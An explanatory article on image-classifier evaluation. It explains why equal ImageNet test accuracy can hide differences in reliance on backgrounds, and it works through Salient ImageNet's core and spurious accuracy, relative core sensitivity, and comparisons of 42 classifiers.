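# Why Test Accuracy Does Not Settle the Quality of an Image Classifier: Equal Accuracy, Different Core Accuracy

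## What test accuracy measures, and what core and spurious features are

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Developers collect photographs that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal settings, usually millions of numbers, until its answers match most of the labels. The rule that links pixels to labels therefore comes from training and is not written by the developers. They then run the classifier on a test set, a collection of labelled photographs kept out of training. Clean accuracy, or standard accuracy, is the share of these unaltered photographs that the classifier labels correctly.

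Developers commonly use test accuracy, the share of test images a classifier labels correctly, to rank and choose between classifiers. It does not show which parts of each image led to the correct answers. One classifier may recognise cows by the animal itself and another mainly by the pasture around it. If nearly every cow in the test set stands on pasture, both can reach the same score. To expose this difference, researchers introduced core accuracy, which is the accuracy that remains when they add random noise to the parts of the image outside the object.

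### ImageNet and the held-out test set

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard benchmark for object recognition through a yearly competition begun in 2010. The version in use since 2012 has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Each class has 732 to 1,300 training images and 50 validation images. Because the organisers keep the test labels hidden, researchers usually report accuracy on the validation images, which in practice serve as the test set.

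For each class, the organisers searched several image search engines for the object's name and synonyms, and for translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then checked whether each photograph contained the object. The labels are accurate. When Russakovsky and colleagues inspected 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors. The organisers collected the validation and test images with the same search strategy as the training images, and divided them at random.

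A test set built this way shares the regularities of the training set, including unintended ones. If a search for "cow" returns mostly cows on grass, grass appears with the label at about the same rate in both sets. The workers confirmed that a cow was present but were not told to balance the settings in which cows appear. Test images from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and images from a different source are out-of-distribution.

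In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy problem, telling stars from moons. In every training picture, a star appeared at the top right or bottom left, and a moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing once the shapes could appear elsewhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A test that keeps the same arrangement cannot show which of these rules a network has learned, however many pictures it contains.

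Wildlife photographs show a similar effect at a more realistic scale. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on images from motion-triggered cameras at ten fixed locations in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of the animals in images that the same cameras took on other days, and 41.04% at nine new locations in the same region with the same species. When they trained a classifier on images cropped to the animal, the gap between familiar and new locations shrank from 22 to about 11 percentage points. The wider scene therefore seems to explain part of the gap. Lighting and camera type, which also vary between locations, may explain some of the rest.

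### Core and spurious features

*Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines a core feature as a visual feature that is always part of the object named by the label, and a spurious feature as one that often appears with the object but is not part of it. Later work on core accuracy builds on these definitions. For the label "cow", the head and hide are core features and the grass is a spurious feature. Beery and colleagues illustrated the difference with a commercial image-tagging service. It returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on an Alpine pasture, but for a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" and no animal.

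Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the class. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spuriosity Rankings* that water is spurious for "otter" but core for "lakeshore". Similarly, flowers are core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". A single list of suspect features for all classes will therefore be wrong for some of the classes.

What counts as part of an object is also partly a matter of convention. In an early study, Singla and Feizi told Mechanical Turk workers that a feature was spurious if it could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog is still recognisable without visible limbs. The researchers changed the wording to "part of the object definition", which made limbs core. Both wordings are reasonable, but they would give different core accuracies for the same classifier.

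In statistics, a "spurious" correlation is one that is not causal, for example one that arises by chance or through a third factor. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how machine learning researchers use the term and found that few rely on the causal definition. Most call a correlation spurious for one of four reasons: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not carry over to new data, a person would not use it, or it causes social harm. Defining spurious features as those that are not part of the object fits mainly under the first reason. By that definition, grass is spurious because it is not part of a cow, even if using it never causes a classifier to make a mistake.

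This matters because spurious features are often useful. Singla and Feizi also give a more formal version of their definition, which they describe as incomplete. Let L be the label, C the core features and S the spurious features. The assumption is that, once C is known, S carries no further information about L:

P(L | C, S) = P(L | C)

The grass would add no information if the classifier had a perfect view of the animal, but photographs rarely offer one. When the cow is small, blurred or half hidden, the classifier can determine C only with uncertainty, so the grass helps. People use context in the same way, and *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) notes that the background may be necessary when the object is blurry or distorted.

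Using context this way improves a model's results in both training and in-distribution testing. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regularised linear regression, a simple family of models, has a trade-off between how strongly a model picks up spurious correlations and how large its test error is. This implies that such correlations can improve performance on data from the training source. A classifier that ignored grass could thus score slightly worse on an ordinary test set than one that used it.

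### Why an average can hide the difference

Clean accuracy is a weighted average. Suppose that the test images fall into subgroups that share a label and some further attribute, such as cows on grass and cows elsewhere. If subgroup g makes up a share w(g) of the test set, and the classifier labels a fraction a(g) of that subgroup correctly, then

accuracy = w(1) × a(1) + w(2) × a(2) + … + w(k) × a(k)

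where the k shares add up to 1. The fraction a(g) is the subgroup accuracy. A subgroup with a small share has little influence on the total, even if the classifier fails on most of it.

In a hypothetical test set, 95% of the cow photographs show grass. Model A relies heavily on the grass and correctly labels 98% of the photographs with grass but only 40% of those without it. Model B is 95.1% accurate on both kinds. Model A's overall accuracy is also 95.1% (0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40%). On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, model A would score 69%.

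| Test photographs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 98% | 95.1% |
| Cows elsewhere | 40% | 95.1% |
| 95% on grass, 5% elsewhere | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Half on grass, half elsewhere | 69% | 95.1% |

The example follows a general rule. Let p be the share of the rare subgroup, so that the common subgroup has share 1 − p. Write d(common) for model A's accuracy minus model B's on the common subgroup, and d(rare) for the same difference on the rare one. If the two models tie on average, the weighted differences must cancel:

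(1 − p) × d(common) + p × d(rare) = 0

Solving for the difference on the rare subgroup gives

d(rare) = −((1 − p) / p) × d(common)

At p = 0.05, the multiplier is 19. Model A's lead of 2.9 points on grass corresponds to a deficit of 19 × 2.9 = 55.1 points elsewhere, which is the difference between 95.1 and 40. The multiplier is 4 if the rare subgroup makes up a fifth of the test set, and 99 if it makes up a hundredth.

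The same algebra covers any other mix of photographs. If the rare subgroup has share q in a new test set, model A's accuracy minus model B's becomes d(common) × (p − q) / p. The models tie when q equals p, and the difference grows in proportion to the distance between q and p. With q = 0.5 it is 2.9 × (−9), or −26.1 points, as in the last row of the table. The importance of the hidden difference therefore depends on where people will use the classifier. On photographs that match the original test set, the two models have the same overall error rate, although their errors fall on different images.

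Looking more closely at the common photographs would not help much either. Accuracy on the rare subgroup must lie between 0% and 100%, so at p = 0.05 two models with equal test accuracy can differ by at most 5.3 points on the common subgroup. In a class with 50 validation images, as in ImageNet, 5% is two or three photographs. On average, model A would label about 1.0 of them correctly and model B about 2.4, and model A would make up the difference of 1.4 among the other 47 or 48. Chance alone could produce differences of that size, so a test of this question needs many more images of the rare kind than a random sample supplies.

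Subgroups can also be defined by disease type instead of background. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) gives the example of lung cancer, where some aggressive types are less common than other types. A learning algorithm could raise its overall accuracy by concentrating its errors on images of the aggressive types. This rare subgroup matters most to patients, which is a reason to report the lowest subgroup accuracy (worst-group accuracy) alongside the average.

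This arithmetic limits how two models with the same average accuracy can differ. If they perform equally on the common photographs, they must also perform equally on the rare ones. The arithmetic does not establish that real classifiers with equal average accuracy differ in their accuracy on common and rare photographs.

### Three kinds of test

Researchers have three main ways of altering the test images or sorting them differently to find out whether a classifier behaves more like model A or model B.

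To test which parts of an image a classifier relies on, researchers mark where the core or spurious features lie, add random noise to one of these regions, and check whether the classifier still gives the right label. Core accuracy is measured with a test of this kind. The test does not measure how often the classifier will fail on ordinary photographs.

The type of corruption affects the result. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out pixels pushes predictions towards unrelated classes and makes it harder for the model to use what remains visible. A drop in accuracy may therefore reflect the black patch as well as the loss of the feature. Singla and Feizi chose noise over black patches for a similar reason, and in their main tests kept it weak enough to preserve the image's content. Wang and colleagues object that corrupting regions still gives the classifier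 out-of-distribution images.

Researchers can test a classifier by cutting the object out of a photograph and placing it on another background. This can show how much the class information in a background changes the classifier's answer when the object stays the same. It cannot show how the classifier handles objects that occur in unusual places, because the composite images are artificial. Rough edges around the object and traces of the old background may also affect the result. Xiao and colleagues controlled for this by comparing composites that used backgrounds from the object's own class with composites that used backgrounds from random classes. Both sets contain the same kind of cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference between them is a better estimate of the background's influence than a comparison with the original photographs. A more recent benchmark, in *Concept Regions Matter* (2025),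 pairs each of 33 classes with every background on a common list that includes water, snow, forest and desert, so that no background is tied to a single class.

Researchers can also compare unaltered photographs that show the usual cue with those that do not. Wang and colleagues found spurious features for 357 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Within each of these classes, they ranked the images by how strongly the spurious features appear, with otters in water at one end, for example, and otters on land at the other. The spurious gap is the drop in accuracy between the two ends. This test can show how a classifier performs on real photographs without the usual cue, but it cannot by itself show that the missing cue caused the errors.

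Photographs from unusual settings may be harder to classify for reasons other than a misleading background. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, using animal photographs sorted into common settings, such as polar bears on snow, and uncommon ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP, a widely used model trained on images paired with text, was 15.0 percentage points less accurate on the uncommon set. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, a gap of 8.5 points remained.

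## Salient ImageNet: marking the object and corrupting the rest

To measure core accuracy, researchers need to know which pixels in each image belong to the object. Singla and Feizi used the neurons of a trained network to mark regions of each image, and asked people to judge only a few images per neuron. This saved the work of drawing masks by hand for all of ImageNet, and it could reveal cues that people would have missed if asked to list suspect cues in advance. The resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet, consists of ImageNet photographs with masks for their core and spurious features.

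### Turning neurons into masks

ResNet-50 is a widely used image classifier with 50 layers. Just before it computes its class scores, it reduces the image to 2,048 numbers, each the activation of one neuron. Singla and Feizi used an adversarially trained version, meaning one trained on images with small changes chosen to cause errors. Neurons in such networks often respond to patterns that people can recognise, such as a bird's head or a stretch of water.

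The network's score for class i is a weighted sum of the activations:

score(i) = w(i,1) × r(1) + w(i,2) × r(2) + … + w(i,2048) × r(2048) + b(i)

Here r(j) is the activation of neuron j, w(i,j) is the weight that training gave to this neuron for class i, and b(i) is a constant. Singla and Feizi took all training images that the network assigned to class i and averaged each neuron's activation over them. They then multiplied this average by the weight:

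importance(i,j) = average r(j) × w(i,j)

The importance of neuron j for class i is its average contribution to the score for that class. For each class, the researchers kept the five most important neurons. An earlier method had selected the neurons most closely associated with the network's errors. That method can miss a spurious feature that leads to correct answers, which test accuracy does not reveal either.

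Five workers on Mechanical Turk then judged each pair of a class and a neuron. They saw the five images that activated the neuron most strongly, each with a heatmap of the region responsible. They also saw copies of the images that the researchers had altered to raise the activation. The copies help when a heatmap covers several things. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires. The workers decided whether the neuron's focus was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose "separate object" or "background", the researchers labelled the neuron spurious for that class.

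The first study covered 232 classes on which ResNet-50 networks had been especially accurate or especially inaccurate. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-neuron pairs to be spurious, and these belonged to 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they judged all five neurons to be spurious.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the procedure to the other 768 classes. The combined dataset, Salient ImageNet-1M, has 4,370 core pairs and 630 spurious pairs. Of the 1,000 classes, 357 have at least one spurious feature, and in 15 all five features are spurious. Although the first 232 classes were unusual, their share of spurious pairs (13.8%) was close to that of the remaining classes (12.2%).

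The researchers make a mask from a neuron's activation at each position in the image, taken before the network averages over positions. They rescale these values to between 0 and 1 and enlarge the map to the size of the image. This soft mask has values near 1 where the neuron responds strongly and near 0 where it does not.

Workers had judged each neuron from only five images, so its map might mark a different feature in other images. To check, Singla and colleagues took the 260 images of each class with the highest activation and showed workers 15 of them. The workers confirmed that the maps marked the same feature throughout for 96.48% of the core pairs (4,216 of 4,370) and 86.83% of the spurious pairs (547 of 630), so the core masks are more reliable than the spurious ones.

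All of these images come from ImageNet's training set. Salient ImageNet-1M's 226,946 test images and 1,054,221 training images add up to ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images. Most ImageNet classifiers were therefore trained on the images that researchers use to measure their core accuracy, so their clean accuracy is likely to be higher on these images than on new photographs.

### Two definitions of core accuracy

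Both definitions add random noise to an image in proportion to a mask. Let x be the image, m the mask, and z an array of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The corrupted image is

x + σ × z × m

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel and σ sets the strength of the noise. Pixels where the mask is 1 receive noise of full strength, and pixels where it is 0 stay as they were.

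In the original definition, Singla and Feizi used the images of class i that have at least one spurious mask, a set written here as DS(i). If an image has several spurious masks, they merge them into a single mask s by taking the highest value at each pixel. With h(x) as the label that the classifier gives to image x,

core accuracy(i) = share of images x in DS(i) for which h(x + σ × z × s) = i

For spurious accuracy, they used the set DC(i) of images with at least one core mask, and merged the core masks into a single mask c:

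spurious accuracy(i) = share of images x in DC(i) for which h(x + σ × z × c) = i

They then averaged each measure over the classes. A classifier that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. But for the four standard classifiers Singla and Feizi tested, noise on the core regions lowered accuracy about as much as noise on the spurious regions. They concluded that the classifiers did not distinguish between the two kinds of region.

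Singla and colleagues later found three faults in this definition:

- The two measures used different images. Only 357 classes have a spurious mask, while 985 have a core mask, so the resulting numbers were not comparable.
- Core accuracy depended on the spurious masks, which are the less reliable ones.
- Core and spurious masks could overlap, so noise meant for the background could also cover much of the object.

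The revised definition uses core masks only, and treats everything outside them as spurious. Because the core masks often fail to cover the whole object, the researchers first widen (dilate) them. In each of 15 rounds, they replace every value in the mask with the highest value in the surrounding square of five by five pixels. The mask can therefore grow by up to 30 pixels in each direction, on an image 224 pixels wide. If d is the dilated core mask, the revised measures are

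core accuracy(i) = share of images x in DC(i) for which h(x + 0.25 × z × (1 − d)) = i

spurious accuracy(i) = share of images x in DC(i) for which h(x + 0.25 × z × d) = i

Both measures now use the same images, neither needs a spurious mask, and the two noisy regions hardly overlap. The dataset's website, Salient Imagenet, has code that merges each image's masks into a single core mask.

After the revision, a ResNet-50 had a core accuracy of 84.5% and a spurious accuracy of 57.6%, and all 42 classifiers in the new comparison scored higher on core than on spurious accuracy. The earlier finding that classifiers do not distinguish between the regions was therefore probably due largely to the masks.

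The revised definition also has weaknesses. Dilation protects a margin around the object from noise, so water right next to a duck can stay visible and raise the classifier's core accuracy. The definition also leaves out the 15 classes for which workers found no core feature, and classifiers may rely on the surroundings most in these classes.

### Results for single classes

Singla and Feizi also tested a standard ResNet-50 by adding noise of strength 0.25 to one feature at a time. One of the clearest results was for the class "drake" (a male duck), on which the classifier had a clean accuracy of 95.4%. Noise on a spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. These losses correspond to 27 and 3 of the 65 images tested per feature.

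In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature similarly lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature did. This criterion is fairly weak because it compares only one feature of each kind. A class can meet it even if the classifier depends heavily on another core feature.

The spurious regions also received more noise in total, because the neurons' maps differ in size and intensity. Singla and Feizi therefore repeated the test on 15 of these classes with stronger noise on the core regions, so that the total noise was about the same. They report similar trends, but their figures for individual classes are more mixed. The table shows the accuracy loss in percentage points for six of the classes. For "drake", which has several features of each kind, the table shows the smallest loss from a spurious feature and the largest from a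 core feature.

| Class | Noise on spurious region | Noise on core region, same strength | Noise on core region, similar total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 41.5 | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Ringlet (a butterfly) | 36.9 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| Lycaenid (a butterfly) | 43.1 | 3.1 | 16.9 |
| House finch | 24.6 | 3.1 | 60.0 |
| Jacamar (a bird) | 21.5 | 0.0 | 38.5 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 27.7 | 0.0 | 41.5 |

The spurious region still matters more for the drake and the two butterflies, but the core region now matters more for the house finch, jacamar and coucal. Neither comparison is clearly right, because equal strength puts less total noise on a small core region, while an equal total makes that region much noisier. The count of 34 classes uses noise of equal strength and would probably be lower with equal totals.

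A classifier can also rely on the same cue much more for some classes than for others. One of the neurons was spurious for several animals that live in or near water. Adding noise to the region it marks lowered accuracy by 41.5 points for "drake" and 27.7 for "hippopotamus", but only 4.6 for "black swan" and 3.1 for "American coot". So the classifier does not always depend on a cue that often appears with a class in the training images.

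Two classes with perfect clean accuracy can have very different core accuracy. The classifier correctly labelled every "triumphal arch" and "ostrich" image used in the test. With noise of strength 2.0 on the spurious regions, eight times as strong as in the other tests, accuracy was still about 40% for the arch but almost 0% for the ostrich. Because the comparison uses the original definition, some of the difference may come from how much of each object the spurious masks happened to cover. The comparison also involves only one classifier, so it does not show whether two classifiers with equal clean accuracy can differ in the same way.

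### What the method misses

The method examines only five neurons per class. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features among the fourth and fifth neurons than among the top three, which suggests that examining more neurons would reveal more spurious features. They acknowledge that this limit makes their core accuracy incomplete. The revised definition is less affected because it adds noise to everything outside the object, whether or not workers have identified a spurious feature there.

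Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, argue that the choice of neurons is also a problem. The five most important neurons for a class often respond to very similar images, so they can miss a cue that appears in only some of the photographs. For example, a feeder is clearly visible in 15% of the training images for "hummingbird", but none of the top five neurons detected it. Neuhaus and colleagues looked instead for combinations of neurons that capture how the images within a class differ from one another. They found the feeder this way, along with graffiti for "freight car" and plants for "koala", two classes for which the earlier method had found no spurious feature.

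The masks come from a single network, whose accuracy on ImageNet Neuhaus and colleagues measured at 57.9%, compared with more than 80% for the standard classifiers they tested. They found that the spurious features of a similar adversarially trained network usually affected standard classifiers too, but a standard classifier may also use cues that the adversarially trained network does not respond to.

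Singla and Feizi also note that their approach may not work for signals with no particular location in the image, such as a person's gender or race. A heatmap cannot isolate such a signal, so workers cannot label it and noise cannot remove it separately. For example, if a classifier uses a person's apparent gender to predict an occupation, the evidence may lie in the face, hair and clothing, all of which a core mask could cover. Core accuracy could then be high even though the classifier relies on a cue its developers would reject.

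### Whether using context is a fault

Judging a classifier by its core accuracy assumes that dependence on the surroundings is a weakness. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) argues instead that researchers too often dismiss the link between objects and their usual backgrounds as spurious and harmful, although context is important for recognition.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) separated objects from backgrounds in ImageNet photographs and tested 35 models. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points when they placed the objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds, though some of this loss may come from the artificial look of the images. When they removed the object and filled the gap, six representative models still chose the correct label for 13.3% of the images on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The models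 therefore rely mainly on the object, but the background helps.

The same information lowers accuracy when the background does not fit the object. Bersch and colleagues also placed objects on the backgrounds of other classes and ranked the combinations by how closely the two classes are related. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related ones. Most backgrounds followed this pattern, but a minority, more often scenes with human surroundings, had the opposite effect.

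Singla and colleagues give an example of each effect. In one photograph, most of a matchstick is outside the frame, but the network still labels it correctly because of the flame, a spurious feature for "matchstick". In another, the network mistakes a fireboat for an airship, apparently because part of the picture resembles a cloudy sky.

To find out which effect is more common, they compared the images that the network correctly assigned to each of 324 classes with the images of other things that it wrongly assigned to that class. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images activated the spurious features more strongly and the core features less strongly than the correct ones did, which suggests that the spurious features caused the errors. In 17 classes the pattern was the reverse, which suggests that the spurious features helped the network where the core features misled it. The other 223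 classes fitted neither pattern. The analysis counts classes, not images, so it does not show whether the network would label more or fewer photographs correctly without its spurious features. It also covers only the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

Neuhaus and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the contribution of the spurious features they had found from the scores of their own adversarially trained network. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. They regard this loss as a good sign. Some of the new errors occurred in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", where the object is often not visible in the cropped test image. The network had been marked correct for naming an object that was not in the picture, though such a guess might still be useful to someone sorting sports photographs.

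Removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when the core features contain all the information needed. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved this for linear regression with fewer training examples than features. In a simple version of their example, the target is y = 2a + 2b, where a and b are core features, and the spurious feature is s = a + kb for some number k. The only training example has a = 1, b = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Many rules fit it, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

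Without s, the procedure learns y = 2a and gives b no weight. With s, it learns y = a + s, because the squared weights then add up to 2 instead of 4. Since s = a + kb, this rule is equivalent to y = 2a + kb. The correct weight on b is 2, so the rule with s is closer to the truth when k is between 0 and 4, and further from it when k is below 0 or above 4. The spurious feature adds no information about y once a and b are known, but including it changes the model's predictions for cases that the training data do not cover.

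Khani and Liang found similar effects in small neural networks. In one experiment, a network had to tell from photographs of celebrities whether a person was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. When they removed the input that recorded whether the person wore earrings, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 82.5%. The effect on the subgroups was much larger:

| Subgroup | Share of photographs | With earrings input | Without it |
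|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Lipstick and earrings | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |

The spurious feature slightly improved average accuracy but badly hurt accuracy on the smallest subgroup. The loss of average accuracy from removing such a feature can sometimes be avoided. The network had learned from only 1,000 labelled photographs, and in a similar experiment with handwritten digits the gap shrank as the training set grew. When Khani and Liang also trained the lipstick network on 50,000 unlabelled photographs, it reached 83.2% without the earrings input. Singla and colleagues used a different training method to raise the core accuracy of a ResNet-50 without reducing its clean accuracy.

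Part of the dispute is about what "spurious" means. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and identified four reasons for calling a correlation spurious. The most common was that the correlation does not carry over to new data (126 papers), followed by irrelevance to the task (104). They also point out that relevance depends on the list of labels. One ImageNet photograph labeled "tench" shows a person posing with a fish they caught. Only the fish counts as relevant, because ImageNet has a class for tench but none for anglers.

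A low core accuracy shows that a classifier depends on the surroundings. As with the cows on grass, whether this is a fault depends on where people will use the classifier. Neuhaus and colleagues propose a narrower test that partly avoids this question. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to produce the label when the object is absent. They searched nine million photographs for images that show such a feature without the object. They found 77 photographs without a hummingbird, many of them of red flowers, that four classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". The search shows that such errors exist, but not how often they occur. In some photographs, the classifiers labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. The ordinary test set does not reveal this error, because feeders appear in ImageNet only with hummingbirds.

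## EfficientNet-B4, Inception-V4 and 40 other classifiers compared

In a test by Singla and colleagues, the image classifiers EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 had almost the same clean accuracy, 87.18% and 87.55%. With noise added to everything outside the object, EfficientNet-B4 labelled 91.16% of the images correctly and Inception-V4 81.93%, a difference in core accuracy of 9.23 percentage points. The researchers concluded that standard accuracy is not enough to characterise a model's quality.

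Other models in the same comparison support this conclusion better than EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 do. Much of EfficientNet-B4's lead comes from a general resistance to noise, and the two models differ in accuracy on ImageNet's ordinary validation images.

### The 42 classifiers

EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 are among 42 classifiers that other developers had already trained. Singla and colleagues took most of them from timm, a public library of image models, and tested them unchanged. They measured core accuracy by its revised definition, with noise of strength 0.25.

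Of the 42 models, 22 are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image and so respond to a pattern the same way wherever it appears. These include EfficientNet-B4, Inception-V4 and the ResNets. The other 20 are transformers, which cut the image into square patches and learn how much each patch should influence the others. The 32 in a name such as ViT-B/32 is the width of a patch in pixels.

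The models also differ in their training. Most learned from ImageNet's labels in the ordinary way, and four are adversarially trained ResNets. Seven are self-supervised, meaning they first learned from unlabeled images and then received a final layer trained with labels. The last four are CLIP models used "zero-shot", without training on ImageNet's labels. They compare each image with eight short captions per class and choose the class whose captions fit best.

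Across the whole set, clean accuracy is a rough guide to core accuracy. The five models with the highest clean accuracy all have a core accuracy above 91%, and the five with the lowest are all below 70%. The guide is much less useful for models that are close together. Eight of the 42 have a clean accuracy between 87.0% and 87.7%:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS | Rank by RCS |
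|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.18% | 91.16% | 82.32% | 0.33 | 2 |
| ConViT-Tiny | 87.23% | 84.30% | 76.95% | 0.19 | 7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 87.62% | 82.55% | 74.67% | 0.18 | 8 |
| Inception-V4 | 87.55% | 81.93% | 67.70% | 0.28 | 6 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 80.81% | 60.79% | 0.34 | 1 |
| MoCo-v3 ViT-B | 87.38% | 79.73% | 63.34% | 0.29 | 5 |
| ViT-S/16 | 87.59% | 79.24% | 60.43% | 0.31 | 3 |
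| SimCLR ResNet-50 | 87.13% | 75.06% | 53.46% | 0.30 | 4 |

ConViT and ViT are transformers, and DINO, MoCo-v3 and SimCLR are methods of self-supervised training. RCS is relative core sensitivity, explained below.

The eight models are within 0.6 points of each other in clean accuracy, but their core accuracy ranges over 16.1 points. With more than 200,000 test images, random variation in which images were chosen could explain a few tenths of a point at most. Large differences also appear between models other than EfficientNet-B4. ConViT-Tiny and the SimCLR ResNet-50 differ by only 0.10 points in clean accuracy but by 9.24 points in core accuracy, almost exactly the difference in the original pair.

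Similar differences appear within single classes. Singla and colleagues also added noise to one spurious feature at a time, using the 65 images of the class that show it most strongly. A ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B7, a larger relative of EfficientNet-B4, had identical clean accuracy on the images for each of these four features:

| Class | Clean accuracy of both models | Loss for ResNet-50 | Loss for EfficientNet-B7 |
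|---|---|---|---|
| Dung beetle | 98.5% | 50.8 points | 6.2 points |
| Speedboat | 98.5% | 56.9 points | 10.8 points |
| Beaver | 96.9% | 43.1 points | 21.5 points |
| Worm fence | 95.4% | 26.2 points | 7.7 points |

Both models correctly classified 64 of the 65 unaltered dung beetle images. Adding noise to the spurious region reduced the ResNet-50's correct answers by 33 and EfficientNet-B7's by four. The researchers chose these features as illustrations, so the size of these drops is not typical of ImageNet as a whole.

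### What a loss under noise can show

The test is based on the premise that noise in a region should not change a classifier's answers if the classifier does not use that region. If accuracy falls, the classifier must have been using the region, or must at least be disturbed by the noise there. However, a classifier may use a region heavily and still lose little accuracy, because it can recognise the contents through the noise.

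EfficientNet-B4 was also more accurate than Inception-V4 with noise on the object, by 14.6 points (82.32% against 67.70%), so it did better with noise in either place. Relying more on the object and less on the surroundings can't by itself explain this, because noise on the object should then have lowered its accuracy more.

Core accuracy equals the average of core and spurious accuracy plus half the gap between them. EfficientNet-B4's average is 11.9 points higher than Inception-V4's, but half its gap is 2.7 points smaller, so its core accuracy is 9.2 points higher. By this measure, the whole lead comes from EfficientNet-B4's higher accuracy under noise in general.

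Comparing models by the gap alone would also be unfair, because it would penalise those that resist noise well. Such models have high core accuracy and high spurious accuracy, which leaves little room for a gap between them.

### Relative core sensitivity

RCS is meant to correct for this by dividing the gap by the largest gap possible for a model with the same general resistance to noise. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues had introduced the same measure under the name relative foreground sensitivity in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (2022). They added noise at several strengths, with ten random draws per image at each, whereas Singla and colleagues used a single strength.

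Let C be core accuracy and S spurious accuracy, both written as fractions between 0 and 1. Their average,

a = (C + S) / 2

serves as a rough measure of general resistance to noise. If g is the gap C − S, then

C = a + g/2 and S = a − g/2

Because C cannot be greater than 1, g can be at most 2(1 − a). Because S cannot be less than 0, g can be at most 2a. The smaller of these limits is the largest possible gap, so

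RCS = (C − S) / (2 × min(a, 1 − a))

RCS ranges from −1 to 1. It is 0 if noise does equal damage in both regions, and positive if noise on the object does more damage. It reaches 1 if core accuracy is perfect or spurious accuracy is zero, provided the two accuracies differ.

For EfficientNet-B4, a is 86.74%, which leaves 13.26% to the upper limit:

RCS = (91.16 − 82.32) / (2 × 13.26) = 8.84 / 26.52 = 0.33

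For Inception-V4, a is 74.81%, which leaves 25.19%:

RCS = (81.93 − 67.70) / (2 × 25.19) = 14.23 / 50.38 = 0.28

EfficientNet-B4 is still ahead, but only slightly. For 39 of the 42 models, a is above one half, and the formula then has a simpler reading. Write E(object) for the error rate with noise on the object, and E(outside) for the error rate with noise outside it. Then

RCS = (E(object) − E(outside)) / (E(object) + E(outside))

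so RCS depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. EfficientNet-B4 makes 2.0 times as many errors with noise on the object as with noise outside it, and Inception-V4 makes 1.8 times as many. By this measure the two models rely on the object to a fairly similar degree.

The eight models rank very differently by core accuracy than by RCS. ConViT-Tiny falls from second to seventh, and ViT-B/32 from third to last. The DINO ResNet-50 rises from fifth to first, and the SimCLR ResNet-50 from last to fourth. The rank correlation is −0.24, which for eight models is hardly different from no correlation.

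### Pairs on which the two measures disagree and agree

Two other pairs from the same comparison have even closer clean accuracy. Swin-Tiny and DeiT-Small are transformers, and Wide ResNet-50 is a ResNet-50 with more filters in each layer.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.22% | 84.47% | 57.59% | 0.46 |
| Swin-Tiny | 92.19% | 91.45% | 86.33% | 0.23 |
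| Wide ResNet-50 | 93.09% | 93.36% | 81.40% | 0.47 |
| DeiT-Small | 93.06% | 91.44% | 87.06% | 0.20 |

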